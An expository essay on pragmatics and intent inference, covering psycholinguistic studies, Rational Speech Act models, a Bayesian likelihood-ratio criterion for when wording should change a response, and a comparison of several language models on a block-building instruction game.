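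English speakers can say either "give the editor the draft" or "give the draft to the editor". In *Predicting the Dative Alternation* (2007), Joan Bresnan and colleagues examined 2,360 examples of this choice in recorded American telephone conversations. Their statistical model predicted each choice from features such as the length of each phrase, whether it was a pronoun, and whether the speakers had already mentioned the thing it named. The model was right more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for always guessing the more common form. Speakers tended to put short and familiar phrases first, which is why "give him the draft we talked about on Tuesday" sounds better than "give the draft we talked about on Tuesday to him".

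Bresnan and colleagues also questioned some supposed differences in meaning. Writers do use "give a headache to someone", typically when the sufferer needs a long description, as in "it gives a headache to anyone who tries to read it". Linguists had claimed that people could only say "give someone a headache", because nothing passes from one person to another. The sense of the verb also helped to predict the form, so meaning had some influence. But a listener who knows how long and how familiar the phrases are can usually predict the form from that alone, and so learns little more from hearing it.

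Recordings can't establish why speakers put the short and familiar part first. Victor Ferreira and Gary Dell tested a similar choice in *Effect of Ambiguity and Lexical Availability on Syntactic and Lexical Production* (2000). They had people recall and say sentences like "The coach knew (that) you missed practice", in which "that" is optional. Without it, a listener might briefly take "the coach knew you" as a complete thought. This can't happen with "The coach knew I missed practice", because "I" can't be the object of "knew". People didn't use "that" more in the first sentence, as they should have if they were using it to help listeners. They left it out more often when the next word was easy to retrieve, as in "I knew I missed practice", where the speaker has just said "I". Ferreira and Dell concluded that speakers say whatever is ready and use "that" when the next part isn't. The word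 is therefore evidence of how easily the speaker is producing the sentence, which seldom matters to the listener.

People can stop and revise what they type, so these findings may apply better to a hurried chat message than to instructions a developer has spent a week refining.

Wording can be informative even when the speaker doesn't mean it to be. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes an experiment by Wardlow Lane and colleagues in which speakers hid one object from a partner and then described another. The partner could win extra points by guessing the hidden object, and the experimenters told the speakers to prevent this. When speakers had hidden a large square and had to describe a smaller one, "the square" would have been enough, because the partner could see only one. The speakers still tended to say "the small square", which revealed that the hidden object was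 a larger square.

### "Pick up the tall cup"

Someone looking at a tall cup, a short cup, a tall pitcher and an eraser hears, "Pick up the tall...". Although the pitcher is also tall, listeners tend to look at the tall cup before they have heard the whole noun. There is only one pitcher, so a speaker who wanted it could have said "the pitcher", and "tall" makes more sense as a way to tell the cups apart. Without the short cup, listeners are slower to look at the tall one.

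The inference depends on what people normally say. In a 2003 study by Julie Sedivy, listeners found a yellow banana faster when a green banana was also on display, but a green cup didn't help them find a yellow cup. People rarely mention that a banana is yellow unless they need to, while they often mention a cup's color for no particular reason.

In *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, Grodner and Sedivy (2011) studied what happens when listeners doubt that the speaker chose an adjective for a reason. They tracked the eye movements of 31 people following recorded instructions. Fifteen heard an ordinary speaker. The experimenters told the other sixteen that their speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems. This speaker sometimes misnamed things, such as calling a toothbrush a "hairbrush", and sometimes asked for impossible placements.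 He also added a needless description in 197 of the 234 places where a plain noun would have been enough.

The short cup helped people find the tall one when they heard the ordinary speaker, but it made no detectable difference when they heard the other speaker. Listeners in the second group still turned to tall things as quickly on hearing "tall", so they had kept the word's literal meaning and dropped only the inference. The study was small, and for size adjectives the difference between the two groups was statistically reliable across participants but not across the objects. A larger experiment has since reproduced the main result.

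Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021) tested 48 students in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability* and again found that the inference disappeared with an unreliable speaker. They then played the same odd instructions to 24 more students without mentioning any impairment. Of the 32 instructions mixed in among the test items, 24 had needless adjectives, four left out an adjective the listener needed, and four named the wrong object. The inference disappeared again, so listeners can work out from a speaker's behavior alone that his adjectives mean little.

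It is less clear how oddly a speaker must behave before listeners stop drawing the inference. In a follow-up by Grodner and Sedivy, a speaker overused adjectives but gave no other sign of being unusual, and listeners kept drawing it. Gardner and colleagues found no sign of the inference even at the start of their test, when listeners had heard only nine or ten overloaded descriptions. But they hadn't planned that analysis, and failing to find an effect in a few early trials is weak evidence. Their speaker also used conspicuous phrases like "the small, spotted ladybug", which may have made his habit easier to notice.

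If about ten examples are enough, listeners are probably doing more than slowly adjusting to how often the speaker uses adjectives. Gardner and colleagues suggest that they look for a cause. Once a listener decides that the speaker just talks this way, another adjective needs no explanation. An assistant could likewise treat "urgent" as a habit when a user starts every message with it.

A speaker's habits can also make a new word more informative. Metzing and Brennan reported in 2003 that listeners were slow to find an object when a speaker who had been using one name for it switched to an equally good one. They looked at other objects first, apparently expecting the new name to refer to something new. They were not delayed when a different speaker used the new name. Grodner and Sedivy caution that listeners in that study took about a second to look at the right object, so they may have been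 using a deliberate strategy. But the expectation is sensible. If a user has asked for a "summary" five times and now asks for an "abstract", she probably wants something different, whereas a new user who asks for an "abstract" might just want a summary.

### Speakers with less command of the language

A speaker may also use a word because she doesn't know a better one. In *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers*, Fairchild and Papafragou (2018) asked 114 Americans to rate how much sense written sentences made, including "Some people have noses with two nostrils", which is true but suggests that other people don't. The researchers attributed the sentences either to Emma, a student with a strong Boston accent, or to Yuqi, a student with a strong Chinese accent. Their biographies were otherwise nearly identical, and a separate group judged both women equally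 knowledgeable about the topics.

Participants rated sentences of this kind higher when they came from Yuqi. They were reading, so they can't have been struggling with her accent. The difference was larger among people who were more inclined to take "some" as "not all". *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews a second experiment, in which both speakers had moved from China and only the one with a strong accent got more lenient ratings. Readers apparently responded to how well they thought the speaker knew English, rather than to where she came from.

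In *Pragmatics and social meaning*, Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou asked participants to explain why a speaker listed only the bananas and apples after checking a fridge that also held pears. According to Wu and Cai, participants attributed such an omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was non-native.

Listeners also repair what non-native speakers say. Gibson and colleagues (2017) found in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood* that native English speakers more often took "the mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle when they heard it in a foreign accent. Such repairs are usually kind and correct, but they can go wrong. Wu and Cai describe a 2015 experiment by Shiri Lev-Ari in which people had been clicking on pictures of imaginary beings, such as a witch and Santa. They then heard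 an instruction to click the "ferry", which in their dialect sounds the same as "fairy". The display showed a ferry and a mermaid but no fairy. When the speaker was not a native speaker, listeners more often chose the mermaid, which fit the theme, instead of the ferry they had been asked to click. An assistant that ignored the difference between "polish" and "rework" whenever a prompt contained grammatical errors could make the same mistake.

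Speakers can also lack information. "Some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed only if the speaker would have known that everyone had gone. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, found that readers take this into account as they read. Readers drew a different inference from "some" when the context made it likely that the speaker would know whether "all" was true than when she only might know.

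### A child's word and a random word

In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) changed only what listeners believed about the speaker. In their game, a speaker identifies one of several objects by sending one word or picture from a limited set. Suppose the display includes a red square and a red triangle, and the speaker can send "red" or "triangle" but not "square". A careful speaker who meant the triangle would send "triangle", so "red" should mean the square. Participants were much more likely to draw this inference when they thought the message came from an adult rather than a four-year-old, though people varied a good deal in both groups.

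Even if the speaker picks at random among the true messages, her choice here is evidence about which object she means. If she means the square, she has to send "red". If she means the triangle, she sends "red" only half the time. A listener who initially considers the two objects equally likely should therefore, on receiving "red", put the chance of the square at two thirds. If he thinks there is an even chance that she is a careful speaker, this rises to four fifths. So a listener who doubts that a speaker reasons about her words has grounds to draw a weaker inference, but not necessarily to draw none.

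Listeners can also learn this from experience. Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, had 96 people play a similar game with a careful speaker and with one who picked true messages at random. After each round, participants saw which object the speaker had meant. They became more confident in interpreting the careful speaker's ambiguous messages and less confident in interpreting the random speaker's. Even with the random speaker, they mostly kept choosing the object that the inference favored, which was sensible because it was still right two thirds of the time.

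### Speakers who can't choose and speakers who compete

In the experiments with cups and messages, the speaker is cooperative but may lack skill. A skilled speaker may also have no choice of words, or have a reason to mislead. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments on these two situations, with 1,211 participants. The experiments used equivalent descriptions of a gamble, such as a 90 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of losing. If a listener takes the first description as a hint to accept the gamble, the hint should lose its force when the speaker had no other way to describe it, or when the speaker profits from the listener's mistakes.

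Competition between speaker and listener consistently reduced the framing effect. Limiting the speaker's choice of frame reduced it only sometimes, mostly in experiments where the same people answered under more than one condition. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to how informative a frame is, but that they think about this more readily when they are competing with the speaker than when the speaker had no choice of frame.

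The weaker result is a problem for the view that framing effects come entirely from reasonable inference from the speaker's choice, since removing the choice should then remove the effect. Perhaps people didn't consider whether the speaker could have said something else. They have much more practice at distrusting rivals than at thinking about speakers who must read from a script. Or part of the effect may come from the words' pleasant and unpleasant associations, which remain when the speaker has no choice. Competition might weaken even these, because people become wary of everything a rival says.

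In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie studied 73 pairs of students. One student, the speaker, chose between equivalent descriptions, and the other, the listener, used the description to guess whether a reference point, such as the usual amount, was high or low. For the first sixteen rounds, both scored a point when the guess was right. Speakers chose descriptions based on the reference point, and listeners drew inferences from those choices. For the next sixteen rounds, the speaker scored only when the guess was wrong. The choices then stopped following the reference point, and the guesses stopped following the descriptions. All the pairs cooperated before they competed, so boredom or practice might explain part of the change, but the listeners were right to stop drawing inferences once the descriptions were no longer informative.

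People often have little choice in how they word a request to an assistant. A "Summarize" button sends the same sentence for everyone who presses it. Phones suggest the next word, and translation software picks between synonyms for a user who may not know either of them. Human listeners seem to be bad at taking such limits into account, so an assistant that copies what a typical person would infer might read too much into these requests.

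### Whether models notice who is speaking

Build What I Mean, a block-building game by Bila and colleagues, tests whether a model learns which speaker's omissions it can fill in from context. Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out either the color or the number of some blocks. Context always suggested the correct missing detail for Pia's instructions, but usually not for Lisa's.

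In the first version, each model played 30 sessions and rated its confidence from 1 to 4 after every structure. In the second, it could ask one question per instruction by giving up 5 points, half of what it could win or lose on a structure.

| Model | Drop in confidence with Lisa, incomplete instructions | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures, both speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
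| GPT 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

When the instructions were complete, all three models built more than 95 percent of the structures correctly and gave confidence ratings close to 4 for both speakers. Their ratings for Lisa fell only when her instructions left something out, as people's did, but people's ratings fell further than any model's. GPT's ratings changed with the speaker much as people's did, including a quick recovery when Pia followed Lisa. Gemini's ratings stayed somewhat lower after Lisa's instructions, which was unusual among people, and Claude's barely changed.

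GPT had recognized the difference between the speakers most clearly, but it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it, and Claude asked about most of them. Both could have learned from Pia's replies, which always confirmed the natural inference, but they kept asking her.

The scoring rules give a rough estimate of the points each model loses. Gemini lost almost 59 points per session by asking Pia questions, out of the 200 available with her. On Lisa's twelve incomplete instructions, a player who asks about every one and then builds correctly earns 60 points, while a player who always relies on the natural inference gets four right and eight wrong, for a net loss of 40. GPT's tendency not to ask could therefore lower its score with Lisa by about 100 points.

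People played under different conditions from the models. They could type a question, but nobody answered it and asking earned them nothing. Half of them still asked at least one question, and this half asked in response to 37 percent of Lisa's instructions and 28 percent of Pia's, so they asked more often when the speaker warranted it. This doesn't show that people would have scored better than the models, because they faced no penalty for asking and the figures leave out everyone who asked nothing.

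The question counts are also less reliable than the confidence ratings. The models asked 168 questions in total, which implies only four sessions per model, so GPT's average of 0.25 represents one question across four sessions. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

Bila and colleagues also asked the models to compare the speakers. All the models found Pia easier to follow, but their explanation, that Lisa left out more information, was false. Pia was easier to follow because a listener could work out from context what she had left out, but not what Lisa had left out. A model that makes this mistake might ask Lisa for more detail, which would help, but it might also keep questioning Pia whenever she is brief.

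### When assuming a reason is the costlier mistake

Under these scoring rules, trusting Lisa too much loses more points than trusting Pia too little. Inferring what Lisa left out instead of asking loses 8.3 points on average, while asking Pia a needless question loses 5. The order could reverse if the scoring were different or Lisa were less misleading.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, looked for a more general answer. They considered a robot that learns what a person wants by watching her. A "literal" person just does the task, while a "pedagogic" person chooses her actions to teach the robot. Their literal robot doesn't assume that she is trying to teach it, but it still draws inferences from what she does, so it isn't limited to the literal content of a request.

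Suppose the robot thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone stay on the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes it half the time, so a robot that assumes she is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes she is teaching concludes that grass is forbidden. That conclusion is far too strong if she just happened to take the pavement.

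Milli and Dragan proved that this is the worst of the four combinations whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. Write U(person, robot) for how well the pair does, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P).

The proof takes three short steps:

- The pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic person, so no other robot does better with her.
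- The pedagogic person adapts her behavior to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person does.
- The literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with her.

Given this ranking, a cautious designer has a reason to build the literal robot, because its worst result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. But the literal robot could still do worse on average. Suppose the four payoffs, in order, are 10, 5, 4 and 3.9. The pedagogic robot then scores 5 points more than the literal robot if the person is teaching, and only 0.1 less if she isn't. A designer who thinks that many people teach should choose the pedagogic robot.

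The choice therefore depends on how people behave. Milli and Dragan tested their robots on data from 60 people who had moved around a grid of colored tiles, where some colors were safe and others lost them points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The robots then had to infer from the participants' routes which colors were safe. As the proof predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

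People who mean to teach don't always do it the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The drop explains only part of the result, since the pedagogic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one. Giving it a more accurate model of people's behavior didn't help. A model can get better at predicting what people do without getting better at inferring what they want, because some of the improvement may be in predicting actions that already reveal the goal.

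These participants were choosing paths across tiles. Speakers already share conventions about what words mean, so a writer who types "rework" doesn't need to plan how to teach an editor what she means. The result is more relevant to what people leave out. Suppose a writer asks an assistant to "fix the grammar" in an essay that contains the same paragraph twice. If the assistant assumes she weighed every word, it will conclude that she wants the repetition left alone. But she may have mentioned only the first problem she noticed, in which case she will be glad to hear about the other one. The assistant serves her well in either case if it fixes the grammar and points out the repeated paragraph without deleting it.

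## A criterion based on what wording reveals about intent

A writer who asks an assistant to "fix the grammar" in a draft with a repeated paragraph may want the repetition left alone, or may not have noticed it. To decide between these possibilities, the assistant needs to know how common each kind of writer is and how likely each is to word the request that way. The same two quantities give a general criterion for when a change of wording should change the response.

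Suppose that a person has one of two intents, i₁ or i₂, and that she sends the wording w. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives

P(i₁ | w) / P(i₂ | w) = [P(w | i₁) / P(w | i₂)] × [P(i₁) / P(i₂)].

The fraction on the far right is the prior odds, which compare the two intents before anyone considers the wording. The likelihood ratio, just before it, is how many times more probable the wording is if she has intent i₁ than if she has i₂. Multiplying them gives the odds after the assistant has read the request. All these probabilities are conditional on the context, such as the text she has pasted in and what she wrote earlier.

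A difference in wording carries information about intent when the two wordings have different likelihood ratios in a given context. A change in the response is then legitimate to the extent that the updated probabilities of the intents warrant it, and any further change is spurious dependence. If the ratios are the same, the response should be the same, even when the wordings have little in common. A model over-reads a wording when it responds as if the likelihood ratio were further from 1 than it is, and under-reads it when it responds as if the ratio were closer to 1.

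The criterion combines existing ideas. Information equivalence comes from Sher and McKenzie. Multiplying prior by likelihood comes from Bayesian pragmatics, which treats understanding an utterance as inference about the speaker. Frank and Goodman (2012) used this method in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* to predict which object people would think a word referred to. Neither pair was writing about requests to an assistant. Using the resulting probabilities to choose a response is ordinary decision theory, in which the best response has the lowest expected loss.

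The criterion automatically meets McKenzie and colleagues' requirement that the speaker's reason also justify the response, because its probabilities are about what the person wants done. Wording that reveals only the person's mood does not change those probabilities.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading the verb in a writer's request, an editor thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the writer wants a light edit and a 0.4 probability that the writer wants a rewrite. Writers who want a light edit are 6 times as likely to say "polish" as those who want a rewrite, and writers who want a rewrite are 6 times as likely to say "rework" as those who want a light edit. Both groups are equally likely to add "please".

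The odds in favor of a light edit start at 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. "Polish" multiplies them by 6 to give 9, which is a probability of 0.9. The odds in favor of a rewrite start at two thirds, and "rework" multiplies them by 6 to give 4, a probability of 0.8. "Please" multiplies the odds by 1, so the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

How common a word is doesn't by itself determine how much it reveals about intent. If 3 percent of writers who want a rewrite say "rework", and 0.5 percent of those who want a light edit do, the ratio is still 6. If half of each group says "please", the word is common but carries no information about which edit the writer wants.

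The editor still has to choose a response. Suppose an unwanted rewrite is three times as bad for the writer as an edit that is too light, because she has to restore her own sentences instead of just asking for more. If *p* is the probability that she wants a rewrite, the expected loss is *p* for a light edit and 3(1 − *p*) for a rewrite, so rewriting is better only when *p* is above 0.75. The table adds the word "revise", which writers who want a rewrite are 4 times as likely to use as other writers.

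| Word | Likelihood ratio, rewrite to light edit | Probability of rewrite | Expected cost of light edit | Expected cost of rewriting | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Polish" | 1/6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.70 | Light edit |
| "Please" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.80 | Light edit |
| "Revise" | 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 | Light edit |
| "Rework" | 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Rewrite |

The size of a change in output is a poor guide to whether the change is legitimate. "Revise" and "rework" are similar evidence of intent, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the editor should return nearly the same paragraph for "revise" and a new one for "rework". Both responses are right, even though the words are near-synonyms. "Polish" and "please" differ much more as evidence, but they call for the same light edit.

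Given these harms and this prior, a word justifies a rewrite only if its ratio is above 3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 4.5. The threshold depends on the setting. In a chat window the writer keeps her original, so an unwanted rewrite does her little harm, and "revise" might be enough to justify one. An unwanted rewrite does more harm if the assistant overwrites a shared document, so even "rework" might not be enough there.

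The sudden switch also depends on the editor having only two responses. Suppose she can also ask which edit the writer wants, with a loss of 0.5 on the same scale. Asking is then best when *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.83, so she should ask after both "revise" and "rework".

### Deriving likelihoods from a model of the speaker

The ratio of 6 was an assumption. Frank and Goodman showed how to derive such ratios from a model of how speakers choose words. Their participants saw sets of objects that varied in two features, such as color and shape. One group of 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word, which measured how likely people were to mention each object. A third group, of 263, bet on which object a speaker meant by a familiar word such as "blue".

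The model assumes that speakers favor specific words, choosing each true word in inverse proportion to the number of objects it fits. Its predictions correlated with the first group's bets at 0.98. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior from the unknown-word group gave predictions that correlated with the third group's bets at 0.99, compared with 0.19 for the prior alone. Some predictions were easy, since a word like "blue" rules out green objects. Without the predictions of 0 and 100 percent, the correlation was 0.87.

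This model became the basis of the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the usual version, which has three layers. Suppose a writer can say either "edit", which fits both a light edit and a rewrite, or "rewrite", which fits only a rewrite.

1. A literal listener, L₀, goes by literal content alone and starts with no preference between the intents. On hearing "edit", he gives each a probability of one half. On hearing "rewrite", he is certain.
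2. A speaker chooses her wording by considering how this listener would take it. The probability that she uses wording w for intent i is proportional to exp(α[log L₀(i | w) − C(w)]), where C(w) is the effort the wording takes and α is how strongly she favors the better option. If both words are equally easy and α is 1, she chooses each in proportion to its chance of getting the intent across. That chance is 1 for "rewrite" and one half for "edit" when she wants a rewrite, so she says "rewrite" two thirds of the time and "edit" one third. When she wants a light edit, she has to say "edit".
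3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. "Edit" is 3 times as likely from a writer who wants a light edit, since she always says it and the other writer says it a third of the time. With a prior of 0.6, the probability of a light edit rises to 0.82.

The literal meaning of "edit" fits a light edit and a rewrite equally well, but the word still favors a light edit because a writer who wanted a rewrite would probably have said so. The likelihood ratio is 1 + 2^α, which is 3 when α is 1 and 9 when α is 3, so the more carefully writers choose their words, the more the editor should infer from them. A ratio of 6, as assumed for "polish", requires an α of about 2.3.

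Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula is equivalent to a product of three terms, one each for the wording's truth, informativeness and economy. These correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. RSA thus turns his informal account into one that predicts how strong an inference should be.

The strength of the inference depends on what else the writer could have said. Suppose the writer can also say "edit lightly", which fits only a light edit. If that phrase is as easy to produce as the others, a writer who wants a light edit says "edit" only a third of the time, the same as a writer who wants a rewrite. The ratio for "edit" then drops to 1 and the inference disappears. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, solve it by penalizing longer phrases. If the extra word makes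 "edit lightly" a quarter as attractive, the ratio for "edit" is 2.

Researchers can list every wording available in a laboratory game, but not every way to ask for an edit. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) therefore used a language model to generate the alternatives and to act as the literal listener. In its game, one player gives a clue such as "early winter", and the other guesses a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold. Adding RSA improved the models' clues but did little to improve their guesses, and the strongest models already guessed about as accurately as people without it. So a model may interpret wording well without explicitly doing RSA's calculations.

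### Why a roundabout wording suggests an unusual meaning

Grice's reviewer implied that the singing was awful by describing it at needless length. In 1984 the linguist Laurence Horn described a wider pattern, in which ordinary expressions go with ordinary situations and longer or odder ones, which linguists call marked, go with unusual situations. "John can finish the homework" and "John has the ability to finish the homework" plausibly have the same literal content, but the longer sentence suggests that he won't finish it.

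Bergen and colleagues proved that basic RSA can't produce this inference. If two wordings have the same literal content, the literal listener treats them identically, so the speaker's only reason to prefer one is its cost, which is the same whatever she means. If the short form has a cost of 1, the long form has a cost of 2 and α is 3, she uses the long form about 5 percent of the time, whether the meaning is common or rare. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and adding more layers of listeners and speakers doesn't change it. An editor should therefore infer nothing from the mere fact that a phrase is unusual unless she has reason to think that writers use it more for some edits than for others.

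Bergen and colleagues found such a reason in uncertainty about what words mean. In their extended model, the listener doesn't know which literal meanings the speaker has in mind. Each form might cover both the common and the rare meaning, or only one of them, and the listener averages over these possibilities.

Suppose the common meaning is twice as likely as the rare one, and keep the same costs and α. If the short form covers both meanings and the long form covers only the rare one, a speaker who intends the rare meaning uses the long form 57 percent of the time, because the short form would probably mislead. If the long form instead covers only the common meaning, a speaker who intends that meaning uses it just 14 percent of the time, because the short form already works fairly well.

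This asymmetry slightly associates the long form with the rare meaning, raising that meaning's probability from 33 percent to 37 percent when averaged over all the possibilities. A speaker who expects a listener to reason this way has more reason to use the long form for the rare meaning, and a listener who expects that should treat the long form as stronger evidence of that meaning. In the equations, the probability rises to 50 percent after another round of this reasoning and to 80 percent after one more.

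People behave roughly this way even with signals that have no prior meaning. Bergen and colleagues cite their own 2012 experiment, in which players had three signals of different cost and three meanings of different probability. In a single round, with no chance to agree on a code, players tended to match the most expensive signal to the least likely meaning. Standard game theory doesn't predict this, because the opposite code, though less efficient, would also be stable once everyone used it.

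"Do what you can with this paragraph" may call for a different response than "edit this paragraph". The first wording suggests that the writer thinks the paragraph is in bad shape, and perhaps that she would accept drastic changes. If she always phrases requests that way, though, the wording isn't evidence of either.

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) tested whether language models infer from roundabout wording that something unusual happened. In each of 15 short stories, somebody describes an event either normally or in a roundabout way, as in "caused to die", and the model chooses between a typical and an unusual account of what happened. When asked directly, the model chose the typical account almost every time, even after roundabout wording. The researchers then built a system that used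 a language model for separate steps. It generated other ways to describe each event, ruled out an event if there was a simpler way to describe it, and chose the most likely remaining event. This system chose the unusual account about 80 percent of the time after roundabout wording.

It was also less accurate with ordinary wording, at about 80 percent, while the plain model was close to perfect. The researchers fixed the plain model's under-reading but introduced some over-reading. The language models in the paper date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may need less help.

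### When the intent is already known

If an assistant already knows what a person wants, the probability of that intent is 1 and no likelihood ratio can change it, so wording should make no further difference to the task the assistant performs. To test this, suppose a writer says "polish this" or "rework this", and in both cases adds that she wants the spelling and punctuation corrected and every word kept. The assistant should make the same corrections. If it still moves sentences around after "rework", it is responding to the verb itself rather than to any information the verb gives about her intent.

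The word "fully" matters because intent includes limits and preferences that people leave unsaid. If the writer adds only that she wants "a light edit", the verb can still be evidence of how light the edit should be. Anyone running the test on a model has to make such details explicit first. A model can also pass without interpreting requests well, because a model that ignored verbs altogether would treat both requests alike.

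*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies a related idea in machine learning. It considers programs that predict a label from a text, such as a film's star rating from a review. Some factor Z, such as the film's genre, may affect the text but should not affect the prediction. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if it gives every such version of the text the same label, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′. If replacing a comedy actor's name with a romance actor's changes the predicted rating, the predictor is not invariant to genre.

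A reviewer's opinion of a film causes what she writes about it. Veitch and colleagues proved that when the label causes the text, as it does here, an invariant predictor's output is statistically independent of Z among texts with the same label. Among five-star reviews, for example, the distribution of predicted ratings should be the same for every genre. Intent causes wording in much the same way, so we might expect an assistant's edits not to vary with wording among writers who want the same edit.

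But the program predicting the rating isn't given the rating, whereas the assistant in the known-intent test is given the intent. Suppose a group of writers all want a rewrite but haven't said so. A good editor rewrites for those who say "rework" and edits lightly for those who say "polish". She is right to vary her edits with the wording, even though the intent is the same, because she doesn't know the intent. When the intent is hidden, only features with a likelihood ratio of 1, such as "please" in the invented example, should make no difference to the answer.

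Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of Z to whoever builds the predictor, calling it a "problem-specific judgement" which dependencies are spurious. For requests, the likelihood ratio is a way to make that judgment. A wrong choice of Z can make predictions worse, because invariance may discard useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A helpfulness predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produced, even if that detail is a sign of helpfulness everywhere.

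Research on image recognition had already shown that a model can be too invariant. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that neural networks were too sensitive to changes that didn't matter and too insensitive to many that did. At the time, researchers were concentrating on the first problem and trained models to keep the same answer whenever an image changed by less than a set amount.

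Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training models to resist small changes made them more likely to miss changes that alter the correct answer. Changing only 20 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 could make people read it as a 5, while models trained this way still answered 3. One model was mathematically proven to keep its original, correct answer on 87 percent of test images as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Tramèr and colleagues altered images by hand within that limit, the model agreed with people only 12 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

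"Polish this paragraph" and "rework this paragraph" differ by one word but ask for different amounts of change. A developer who trained a model to give the same answer to all prompts that differ by one word would teach it to ignore that difference. Avoiding this mistake would take a measure of similarity that always places inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding the nearest labeled one. The criterion based on intent is hard to apply for a similar reason, since one must already know how to interpret two wordings to say whether they are information equivalent.

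### Which speakers to assume

A critic could object that likelihoods depend on who is speaking, so the criterion gives no answer until someone chooses a population of speakers. Wu and Cai give the example of "bonnet", which usually means the cover of a car's engine to a British speaker and a hat to an American. In a 2017 experiment by Cai and colleagues, British listeners heard such words and wrote down the first word that came to mind. Their answers shifted toward the American meaning when the speaker had an American accent, even when the researchers altered the recording of the word itself to sound neutral and only the surrounding words carried the accent.

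The speaker's population can also affect the prior. Everyone uses "foundation" for both a cosmetic and the base of a building, but listeners expect the cosmetic more when they hear a woman's voice. Wu and Cai's equation, the logarithm of Bayes' rule for odds, therefore includes the speaker's identity in both the likelihood ratio and the prior odds.

A modest change in the population of writers can change what the editor should do. If "polish" and "rework" are the only verbs available in the invented example, a ratio of 6 for each means that six in seven writers who want a rewrite say "rework", as do one in seven of those who want a light edit. If half of all writers instead pick a verb at random, the ratio for "rework" falls from 6 to 2.1 and the probability that the writer wants a rewrite falls from 0.80 to 0.58, so the editor should make a light edit. "Rework" no longer justifies a rewrite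 once more than about 11 percent of writers choose at random. This is a practical concern because speakers often don't choose their words for a reason.

The answer does depend on the speakers, as the objection says, and it would under any correct account of interpretation. An assistant that gave "bonnet" a single meaning for everyone would misunderstand either British drivers or American hat buyers. The relevant population is the people who might have sent this request, given everything the assistant knows about the sender and the setting. On the website of a garage in Leeds, those people are mostly British. When the assistant can't tell which group a person belongs to, it should average over the groups, weighting each by its likelihood, as the calculation with random writers did.

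A model's defender also cannot pick whatever population makes its behavior look reasonable. Suppose a model rewrites a paragraph after a stray line break. This would be justified only if enough of its users hit the return key twice when they want a rewrite. Researchers can investigate whether they do by giving people a known intent and recording how they phrase the request. Frank and Goodman ran a simple version of this test by telling people which object to refer to and having them bet on which word they would use.

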